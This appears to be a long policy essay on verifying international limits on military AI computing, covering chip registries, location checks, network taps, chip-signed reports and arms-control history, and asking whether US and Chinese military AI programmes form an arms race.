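Aarne and Petrie suggest building a registry of chips and their owners by starting with a census based on manufacturers' records, then having inspectors visit a random sample of chips. Random visits are good at detecting the removal of registered chips. If an army secretly moved 10,000 chips out of a registered stock of a million, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

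One missing chip proves little, though, because chips break and owners throw them away. Aarne and Petrie propose that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that they couldn't routinely explain missing chips by saying they broke. Random visits also reveal nothing about chips that were never registered. Aarne and Petrie think a census could cover most existing chips but concede that governments might make companies falsify their records, which is a particular worry when the government's own army is the hidden customer.

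Location checks would show whether a registered chip had moved, without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was still in Malaysia, since the nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler cannot speed up the signal to make a distant chip seem closer, but could defeat the check by extracting the key and answering from another machine, so the chip has to protect its key against tampering.

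Location tracking under the Chip Security Act, now before Congress, could make chip smuggling harder, but it would do much less for military arms control. The time a chip takes to reply to a signal can show which region it is in, but not whether it is on an army base or in a neighboring office park, or who is renting it.

### When the military version looks like the civilian one

Other technologies have posed the same problem. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe rate each one on two variables to try to explain why states could limit some and not others.

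Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on what the military and civilian versions look like, whether they are developed differently, how states deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, a rival has to look more closely to catch cheating.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and it usually rises as the technology gets cheaper. When integration is high, close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. For example, an inspector who visits a drone factory to check for one banned model may learn how to defeat several others.

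| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of checking | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or limited inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites: hardly any agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". A state there needs to inspect its rival closely to catch cheating, but the rival cannot safely allow it. They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, some of which moved between categories over time.

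### Missile silos and biotechnology

Rockets became easier to limit even though they still had civilian uses. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

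Some historians credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe accept that these helped, but point to a 1971 assessment in which American intelligence distinguished the two kinds of rocket by their design and launch facilities.

In biotechnology, by contrast, germs are microscopic, and the equipment that grows them for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. After the molecular biology discoveries of the early 1950s, the civilian industry spread through medicine and farming. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the weapons but included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheaters while exposing commercial and biodefence secrets. This is almost exactly the dilemma Vaynman and Volpe describe.

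The convention is still an agreement in a category where their theory predicts none. They count it as moderate support because it lacks verification, but treating the main exception as support makes the theory harder to disprove. States also gave up little by signing, since biological weapons are slow and unreliable in battle. They are less likely to accept an unverifiable limit on AI that their armies already use in war.

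Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because its purpose is hidden in software and the same technology supports many others. They recommend rules on behaviour instead. Their cases exclude components such as microprocessors, so they do not directly test a limit on chips. They note that including such components would have made the theory look stronger, but for a poor reason, since states had little to gain from limiting them.

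A chip on its own looks like a dead-zone technology. An army's H100 is the same product as a bank's, and new software can switch it between military and civilian use in minutes. But the history of rockets suggests that states can make a technology easier to distinguish by changing how they deploy it. A missile silo has no civilian purpose, and an army could similarly put its chips in buildings that serve no one else.

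### Three places to run military AI

A dedicated military data centre is the closest equivalent to a missile silo. France's Asgard, for example, is identifiably military because it stands in a military fort. A rival could watch such sites from above, count the large ones and estimate their electrical power. An agreement could therefore limit the number of large military data centres or the power supply of each, and require notice before construction. A power limit would allow more computing as chips became more efficient, so negotiators would have to lower it regularly. Checking a limit on the number of chips would require some access to the building, which armies would resist because one site may handle everything from payroll to targeting. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the centre is easy to distinguish from civilian facilities but highly integrated into the armed forces, like a warship.

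A classified region of a commercial cloud is harder to identify. It consists of servers that a company runs for government customers, separately from its public network. Britain has ordered a service of this kind from Google. From above, the building may look like the company's other data centres. According to Epoch AI, some standard Amazon buildings show no obvious cooling equipment, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips. A rival state would have to rely on the government to declare the region's location and capacity.

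An agreement could then cap the declared capacity and require notice of any expansion. Inspectors would need to check the boundary between the military and civilian servers, and the company would worry about protecting its own trade secrets as well as the army's secrets. The cap would be less reliable than one on a separate military site, because the company could reassign a neighbouring hall to military use much faster than an army could build a new one.

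Ordinary rented servers fall in the dead zone because the army's work may share a building, and sometimes a machine, with that of hospitals and retailers, and the customer can change from hour to hour. Even with a perfect analysis of a site, Epoch AI sometimes does not know who uses it or how much of it they use. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026, Iranian state media claimed that the one in Bahrain was targeted because it supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings's *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Satellite images could show the damage but not whether the claim was true.

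The cloud company knows more, since its billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Ansari rates the use of these records as feasible today. Programs that detect AI training from power use and network traffic have reached 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to fool them. These programs also don't show whether a customer is military. Identity checks could help with that, but an army could rent through a front company or divide its work among several providers.

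A foreign government would have to trust records supplied by its rival's companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute without identity checks on customers, and Beijing would have at least as much trouble with American clouds. A cap on military use of rented servers would therefore rest almost entirely on trust. States could instead exchange figures voluntarily as a confidence-building measure, adopt rules on behaviour, or limit large training runs whoever the customer is.

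### Checking military sites or every chip

Aarne and Petrie examine this choice for a proposed hardware-enabled mechanism called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. It would enclose each AI chip in a tamper-proof casing with a second processor that could report on the chip's work or block some of it. Governments could fit the device only to chips at sites of particular concern ("targeted deployment") or to all new AI chips for data centres ("comprehensive deployment").

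Deploying devices only at known military sites would leave civilian companies alone, as Fujimoto and Benz want, and would require relatively few devices. Aarne and Petrie think governments may often trust their intelligence services to find the military sites that matter. But they also note that an army could get around this by moving forbidden work to civilian chips.

A military could far exceed a limit on its computing power by borrowing a small share of its country's civilian compute. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, the country had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A Chinese military limited to 10,000 H100-equivalents could double its computing power by borrowing 0.5% of that total. The United States has far more civilian compute, so the Pentagon would need an even smaller share to do the same.

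Deploying the devices comprehensively would close most of this gap, because they could show that nobody, military or civilian, had carried out a training run above an agreed size. They would not need to distinguish military from civilian use, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could tell whether the drone it was guiding carried parcels or bombs. The devices would do little to limit how much ordinary inference an army ran on civilian chips. Every cloud company and its customers would also have to accept monitoring, which would remove the main political attraction of a military-only limit.

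Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. Until then, most chips would lack them. Smuggled and stockpiled chips might never have them, and Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards.

Armies' concern for secrecy makes targeted checks more useful than you would expect from the arithmetic. Officers are reluctant to put war plans on machines they share with strangers, so the most sensitive work tends to go to separate buildings and isolated networks, where a rival can look for it. But armies can overcome that reluctance under pressure, as the Israeli military did when it made heavy use of ordinary commercial clouds during the war in Gaza.

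## Can inspectors check computing without learning military secrets?

An army that moves its most sensitive computing into separate buildings makes that computing easier to find, but inspectors who enter the buildings may learn far more than whether the army is keeping an agreement. Coe and Vaynman consider this the main obstacle to arms control of any kind, because access that proves a state is complying can also reveal its weaknesses to a rival (*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2019).

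### When an agreement is possible

Coe and Vaynman, both political scientists, model a state that might arm and a rival that monitors it. In each round:

1. The rival either takes costly action, such as going to war or building up its own forces, or offers the state a settlement.
2. The state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer.
3. If it accepts, it can still arm in secret, which costs money and may fail.
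4. The rival may detect this. Inspectors improve its chances, but what they learn may also help it in a war or an arms race.

An agreement would spare both sides the cost of arming and fighting, so both could gain from one. If spies and satellites cannot check it well enough, inspectors need enough access to deter the state from cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. An agreement is then possible only if:

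access needed to deter cheating ≤ access that is safe to allow

If inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. They could allow perfect monitoring, so each side would notice the other's cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. Distrust therefore prevents arms control only when the inspections needed to overcome it would expose military secrets.

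A simple inequality shows how much detection is enough. A state complies if:

p × L ≥ (1 − p) × G

Here p is the chance that its rival detects cheating, L is what the state loses if caught, and G is what it gains if not caught. With L = 10, p must reach 0.5 when G = 10 and 0.9 when G = 90.

A government that expects a lead in AI to be decisive will estimate that G is very high and assume that its rival does the same. It may also estimate that L is low, because a state with such a lead would have little to fear from punishment. If L fell to 1 while G stayed at 90, p would have to reach about 0.99. Suppose a country can safely allow inspections with a 70% chance of detection. These inspections would be adequate if L and G were both 10, but not if G rose to 90.

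Detection must also come early enough for the other side to respond. Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* that a warning comes too late once a developer has trained and copied a forbidden model. Daley adds that a state confident of winning a decisive lead would have no reason to accept monitoring.

### Inspections that governments resisted

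Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. The office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

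Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If inspectors exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The naval treaties avoided this problem because spies could see a battleship under construction. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile facilities, then decided it could not accept the same access to its own.

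These cases show that governments worried about what inspectors might learn, but not how often this worry, rather than a wish to keep the weapons, prevented an agreement. Coe and Vaynman also had much less evidence of the Soviet government's private discussions than of the American government's.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Technical checks could reduce the danger by giving inspectors the information they need and little else. In one approach, a developer regularly saves a model's parameters during training and records which data it used between saves. Inspectors receive only a hash of each record, a short code that would change if the record were altered but doesn't reveal its contents. Later they choose some records at random, the developer produces the originals, and a computer repeats that stretch of training to check whether the result matches. Inspectors could check inference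 similarly, by rerunning a request and comparing the answers.

Sampling reduces the work of checking. If an army ran a million jobs a day and falsified the records of 1,000, re-running 3,000 jobs at random, or 0.3% of the total, would give a 95% chance of catching at least one false record.

Anyone who repeats the work to check it needs the parameters and the data, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore propose in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the two states build and guard a neutral data centre together. The check would run on the secret files inside the centre, and only its result would leave.

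Accurate records can also fail the check, because different chips may round numbers differently. Researchers have obtained identical results on several Nvidia chips by fixing the order of the calculations. But if one in 10,000 accurately recorded jobs failed to match, 3,000 checks a day would produce about 110 false alarms a year, and a cheater could dismiss a real breach as another false alarm. Logs also don't cover work on undeclared chips. Ansari says this method still needs research, because nobody has a version for large training runs that is both efficient and provably secure.

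### Watching the cables

A developer could leave a forbidden job out of its log. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, would make that harder. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how rival states could use them. A splitter in the optical fibre would copy everything that enters or leaves a group of a few hundred chips to a small device, which would hash it. The inspected state would see the same hashes and recompute them to check that the device was sending nothing else. Inspectors could then demand the data behind any hash and re-run the work in a sealed room at the inspected site. Each side would use its own trusted equipment, and a verdict would leave the room only if both sides' results agreed.

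The hashes hide what the chips are doing, but their number and timing could show how busy the site is. A rigged device could also leak one bit of information each time it faked a fault, so the draft calls for a limit on faults. The greatest weakness is any cable or radio link that bypasses the tap. Both sides would need guards, sensors and regular inspections of the wiring.

Most of the parts exist, though the draft's author knows of no commercial product that can hash traffic in the required way. Harack and colleagues think developers could build and install verification hardware outside the chips after as little as several months of concentrated work. They leave open how much a large network of taps would cost and how long it would take to install.

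A cruder method is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Training a large model on many chips involves far more traffic between them than answering questions does. One American proposal would allow less than 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group. At that speed, sending a 70-billion-parameter model's parameters once would take at least 140 seconds. Transmitting the output of 100,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens per second, would need only about 20 megabytes per second.

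Such a limit reveals almost nothing about the work, but the training methods that let small sites exchange results only occasionally could get around it. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. He rates limits built into chips as speculative and limits on cluster size as achievable in the near term. He found no published analysis of what speed limit would prevent frontier training without disrupting legitimate scientific computing.

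### Reports signed by the chip

The chip itself could report what it has done. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations and its traffic with other chips. It also contains secret keys, fixed at manufacture, that let it prove which software it is running. Combining these features could give inspectors a signed total of its operations without revealing any details of the model.

However, the chip's owner has every opportunity to tamper with it. Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, and people can access them through the chip's control software. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, an Intel technology meant to protect a program even from the computer's owner. A stronger design would scatter 10,000 tiny security circuits across a chip, using less than 1% of an H100's transistors, but nobody has built a working prototype.

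Rival governments also have reason to distrust the manufacturer. Chinese officials have questioned Nvidia about hidden features, and Americans would have similar doubts about Huawei. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, which is one reason they favour simpler devices outside the chip. In April 2026 Ansari judged that the chips' existing protections could not yet cover a training run spread across many chips. Signed counts that could withstand attack by a hostile state are probably years away.

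### Proofs that reveal only yes or no

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could convince inspectors that a statement about secret data is true without showing them the data. An army might prove that none of its logged training runs exceeded 10^24 FLOP, while revealing nothing else about them.

Inspectors could learn secrets even from yes-or-no answers if they can ask repeatedly. Twenty well-chosen questions about the size of a training run could narrow a million possibilities to one, so an agreement would have to fix the questions in advance. The proof also covers only the data the army supplies, so inspectors would still need network taps or another way to check that the log was complete. Such proofs currently take far too much computation for large training runs, and the draft on network taps keeps them as a later option.

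Confidential computing is a more practical substitute. It runs an agreed program on secret data inside a protected part of a chip and releases only the result. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such a check while keeping each side's data private. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace*, thinks regulators and companies could use the approach widely now. But he warns against relying on the current version to protect state secrets from a determined effort by the United States or China.

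### What changes at a military site

An army may lose a data centre if its secrets leak, because a rival needs only the address to target it, whereas a company may lose its advantage over competitors. Harack and colleagues suggest putting some military computers in shipping containers. Engineers from both countries would inspect them at a joint facility, and the army would then move them to secret locations, with monitoring equipment that did not reveal their position. At about 100 chips per container, a service the size of GenAI.mil might need up to 14 containers. Training could stay in large buildings at known addresses. A state that broke the agreement would then risk losing its means of developing new models but would keep enough computing to fight, so its rival would gain less from attacking first.

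A report of a sudden rise in computing could also reveal that an army is preparing an operation. Delaying each report by 30 days would hide this, but 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time. A rival could also store years of reports and use better AI to learn more from them later.

How much inspectors need to see depends on the rule. To enforce a ceiling on the number of chips, they have to count hardware. To enforce a limit on training, they have to distinguish training from other computing. To enforce a ban on letting AI choose targets, they might have to read the requests officers make, which no army at war would allow. Harack and colleagues expect verification of the software inside weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort.

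Negotiators have avoided military sites before. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets for a later attack, and that imperfect monitoring can be enough. An AI agreement could similarly cover only commercial data centres that an army rents, but it would then leave out the army's own buildings, which matter most to a limit on military compute.

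### The neutron detector

Inspectors sometimes need only one narrow measurement. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they used a neutron detector to distinguish banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s. The Soviet Union wanted to convert some SS-20 bases to SS-25 bases. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters, and American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. Opening every canister would have settled the matter but exposed much more of the missile than the detector did.

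The Soviet SS-20 missile carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union used this difference in inspections. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both missiles at Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. At later inspections, the team measured only the outside of each canister while the Soviet side watched and kept its own record. A missile passed if its reading was within 50% of the agreed benchmark; otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random for opening, regardless of the readings.

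According to Sandia Lab News, the two countries later used the same measurements under START and New START to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear.

The detector worked because the treaty depended on a physical difference that both sides could measure and that the Soviet Union could not quickly change. A limit on the number of military chips comes closest to meeting these conditions. Workload checks are much further from meeting them, because an army can change its software in minutes and no single reading distinguishes a forbidden job from a permitted one.

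### Three inspections or seven

Even a good instrument leaves some doubt, and governments have to decide how much they can accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. The United States wanted seven visits a year, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three and regarded more as spying.

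Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The United States had suggested 20 inspections in 1960, according to a chronology in Time. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to its records of the talks, notes that American officials disagreed among themselves. It also describes two conversations, held without an interpreter, after which the Soviet side believed the United States would accept two to four. The American negotiator insisted he had said eight to ten.

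The compliance inequality shows why arithmetic could not settle the dispute. Suppose each visit had a 20% chance of exposing a secret test programme. Three visits would give a 49% chance of detection and seven a 79% chance. Three would be enough to deter cheating if Moscow stood to gain slightly less from it than it would lose if caught. Seven would be enough even if the gain were almost four times the loss. Choosing between them therefore required a judgement about how much secret tests were worth to Moscow.

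Politics also affected how people used the technical evidence. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley, drawing on the historian of verification Nancy Gallagher, explains that opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it was and how much a cheater would risk.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, which removed the need for inspectors, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Negotiators on AI could similarly restrict only what they can check from outside, such as the size of military data centres, and not the work done inside them.

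Later treaties show no fixed standard for verification either. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms agreements from 0 to 100 on how thoroughly they provide for verification. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty scored 54 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, but Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The scores are rough because they depend on the weight given to each kind of check.

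An agreement on AI would require similar choices about how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to catch, how soon, and with what probability. Opponents could cite any imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification was impossible.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance without limiting them. AI that is better at spotting an undeclared run would also be better at extracting secrets from harmless-looking reports. By combining a laboratory's reports with satellite images and data on power use and hiring, a rival might work out when the laboratory's next model was due or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips.

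Fearing this, the inspected state would release less data, which would leave its rival less certain that it was complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement would use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which would increase the fear of spying. Daley thinks better AI would speed up this cycle. He proposes "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that the inspected state can verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

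Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, even though they assume that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms improve fast and that armies use AI for secret work. They expect that states could verify rules on computing in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. A check that revealed only whether a state was complying would remove the conflict between proof and secrecy. They also point out that an inspection gives away no secrets if the rival's spies already know everything the inspectors would learn.

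The history of nuclear arms control mostly supports the optimists. American demands for test-ban inspections fell from 20 to seven, and by March 1963 The Harvard Crimson was arguing that advances in seismology made even seven look unwarranted. Satellites helped make the missile limits of 1972 possible, and the neutron detector reduced the need to open canisters. But seismometers and neutron detectors reveal much less about a country than records from its data centres would. Daley gives no example of his full cycle in practice, and Harack and colleagues have no system that has withstood a hostile state. New tools will probably make it easier to count chips and check commercial training runs. Daley's warning is more persuasive for military sites, where the records are more sensitive and a rival would try harder to exploit them.

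### What joint trials could settle

Experiments could test many of the points in dispute. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent. This international body spent two decades developing and testing methods later used to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too fast for such a long process, so he proposes short, repeated trials, which could begin unofficially or in each country separately.

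A useful trial might use a cluster of 1,000 chips. The operators would run ordinary work, mock military work and a few forbidden jobs that they tried to hide. Inspectors would try to find the forbidden jobs using only the reports an agreement allowed. A team of spies would try to discover the operators' secrets from the same reports, along with power records and satellite images. A second team of spies would work without the reports, to show how much the reports had helped the first team.

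The organisers would measure how many forbidden jobs the inspectors caught, how quickly they caught them, and how many false alarms they raised, then repeat the trial with better AI for everyone. The results would support Harack and colleagues if the inspectors caught more while the reports still gave the spies little help. They would support Daley if the reports' usefulness grew faster for the spies than for the inspectors. Testing network taps, signed reports and re-run samples separately would show which method caught the most cheating per secret exposed.

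Good trial results would still not prove that a method was safe at a real military site. A government that had found a way to defeat the taps would have a strong reason to hide it during the trial and save it for use against its rival.

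## Are defence ministries' AI programmes causing an arms race?

Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race. Two or more states of roughly comparable strength must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and they must do so because of each other rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10% and as high as 25%.

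Whether military AI programmes amount to an arms race depends on why they are growing as well as how much. If two armies buy AI software because it has become cheap and useful, they are modernising, and each would probably continue if the other stopped. Limiting one side's forces reassures the other side only if it was reacting to those forces.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described this reaction with two equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as:

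dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how much the burden of its own arms restrains it. Richardson called g and h grievances, but they can stand for any reason to arm that doesn't depend on the rival's arms.

Suppose both countries start with no arms, and a and g are 1 on both sides. If k is 0.5, each country's arms reach 1.8 after five years and eventually level off at 2, because 0.5 × 2 − 2 + 1 = 0. If k is 1.5, they reach 22 after five years and 295 after ten, and keep growing. In general, the build-up levels off if a × b is greater than k × l.

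A country that ignored its rival (k = 0) would have settled at an arms level of 1. Rivalry therefore doubles the level of arms even in the stable case, so an arms race can occur without escalating indefinitely.

Smith points out that a third country can destabilise a stable pair. With k at 0.6, any two of these countries would reach stable levels of arms. If three reacted to one another, each country's combined reaction to the other two would be 1.2, which is more than the restraint of 1, so their arms would grow without limit. This is a reason to be cautious about applying a two-country model to the United States and China when Russia is arming too.

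Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are harder to test than to solve, because rapid growth in military spending on both sides can also come from each country's own arms industry or from a shared fear of someone else. Smith reports only limited evidence that real military spending follows stable equations like these. India and Pakistan fitted better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

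Fearon objects in *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) that the countries in Richardson's arms race model make no choices. In Fearon's own model, two equal states may stop building arms once neither could gain enough from a sudden build-up. A government that can take over civilian data centres could suddenly expand its military computing by a very large amount, so its rival might need larger forces to feel safe.

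### Would each side hold back if it trusted the other?

States that arm only to protect themselves can still frighten each other. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described this security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Charles Glaser later pointed out that this isn't always bad, since a less secure rival may be easier to deter. It is harmful if the rival responds in kind and both end up poorer or in more danger.

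Whether two rival states can escape an arms race depends on what each would do if it were sure the other would hold back. The numbers below show how much one state values each outcome, and its rival has the same preferences.

| The state's choice | Prisoner's dilemma: rival holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: rival arms | Assurance game: rival holds back | Assurance game: rival arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
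| Hold back | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Arm | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state scores one point more by arming than by holding back, whatever its rival does. Both therefore arm and get 2 points each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither armed. Reassurance doesn't help, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still arm. An agreement can work if the two sides face each other repeatedly and can detect cheating. A state that cheats then gains one point once and loses one in every later round, which deters cheating unless the first gain is decisive.

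In the assurance game, a state arms only because it fears that its rival will. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 4p + (1 − p) and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above 50%. A notification or inspection that raised each side's confidence in the other's restraint from 40% to 60% would therefore lead both to hold back instead of arming, without any threat of punishment.

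American writers disagree about whether Washington and Beijing are playing an assurance game. The Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy says "a decent peace" that China could also accept is possible, which fits that game. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, dismisses this as unfounded. It argues that China is building up its forces for political goals opposed to America's, including a possible invasion of Taiwan. A state with that aim might well arm even if it were sure its rival would not. Yet the institute also says that China strongly prefers international arms control on AI. That would be odd for a state determined to arm regardless, unless it expected to cheat or to give up less than the United States.

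The two countries' incentives may differ from weapon to weapon. Neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so each might hold back from automating nuclear command if it trusted the other to do the same. Both want better drones near Taiwan, and trust would probably make much less difference there.

### Taking risks to finish first

An arms race can also make the weapons less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

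A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − e to a losing team, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a safe winner is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculate how many precautions each team takes when no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

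| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, skill matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, more information makes disaster more likely because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. In the second row, teams that know only their own weakness take large risks, and giving every team full information reduces the danger somewhat. Both rows are safest when teams have no information. Adding competitors can make disaster much more likely. With five teams instead of two, the 0% in the table becomes 60%.

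This result suggests that compute governance could raise the risk when it involves counting a rival's chips, since the count reveals something about the rival's capability. But Armstrong and colleagues assume a single prize that goes entirely to the first team to finish. That describes a race to build superintelligence much better than it describes two armies buying targeting software year after year. The teams in the model also learn about each other's skill but not each other's precautions. Inspections that showed a rival testing its systems carefully might instead lower the risk, particularly if they reduced enmity, since less enmity lowers the risk in every version of the model.

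### Is military spending growing fast enough?

Scharre objects to the term "arms race" mainly because military spending on AI is small. Bloomberg Government estimated the Pentagon's AI research and development at about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. Scharre repeated the argument in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, using an older Bloomberg estimate of about 1%. "That's not even a priority," he said, comparing it with Pentagon spending on a fighter jet. He prefers to call the rivalry an adoption competition. He argued that a one-year lead for American laboratories means nothing if the American armed forces are five years behind the best available AI.

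*The Military AI Competition Between the United States and China*, a master's thesis by Karaca (2026), also concludes that the two countries are not in an arms race. They meet three of its four tests because they disagree about the balance of power, plan their forces with each other in mind, and have a new technology suited to weapons. They fail the fourth because military spending has not risen suddenly and continuously in both countries.

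The spending test may be too blunt, however, because it measures total defence spending. Suppose AI is 1% of a defence budget and doubles every year while everything else stays the same. The whole budget would grow by 1% in the first year and by less than 8% in the fourth. Its growth would pass Wallace's 10% only in the fifth year, when AI spending would reach 32 times its original level. Britain and Germany's rivalry before 1914, one of Scharre's examples of an arms race, was mainly about battleships.

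Measuring AI spending separately would be better, but nobody has consistent figures. The $5 billion figure for 2020 covers research, while most of the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomy in 2026 is for uncrewed aircraft. The apparent growth between them, about 18% a year before inflation, is therefore very weak evidence of an arms race. The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* cites some researchers as saying that China spends about as much as the United States, but both countries keep many of the relevant budgets secret. *AI and Arms Races*, published by the Washington research organisation CEPA, warns that there are so many possible measures that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

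### Are the programmes reactions to each other?

Those who say an arms race has begun can point to direct reactions. In September 2025 China paraded several models of drone designed to fly into battle beside fighter jets. According to The New York Times, Pentagon officials concluded that their own programme was behind and pressed American companies to speed up. The defence company Anduril then began producing a similar aircraft in Ohio three months ahead of schedule, which one official described as part of an effort to close the gap. This is the kind of reaction that Richardson's k represents. But production was already planned, so the parade may only have brought it forward.

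Copying is another sign of an arms race. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a report from Georgetown's CSET, examined thousands of requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for AI to help with command, intelligence and targeting. Probasco told The New York Times that China was building systems that mirrored American ones. One project tried to replicate the Joint Fires Network, which lets a drone on one side of the world direct a strike from the other. But imitation doesn't show that China is spending more than it otherwise would, because armies also copy allies and even past enemies when an idea works. China's work also influences American thinking, as the report treats China's quick prototyping as a further reason for the United States to reform how it buys weapons.

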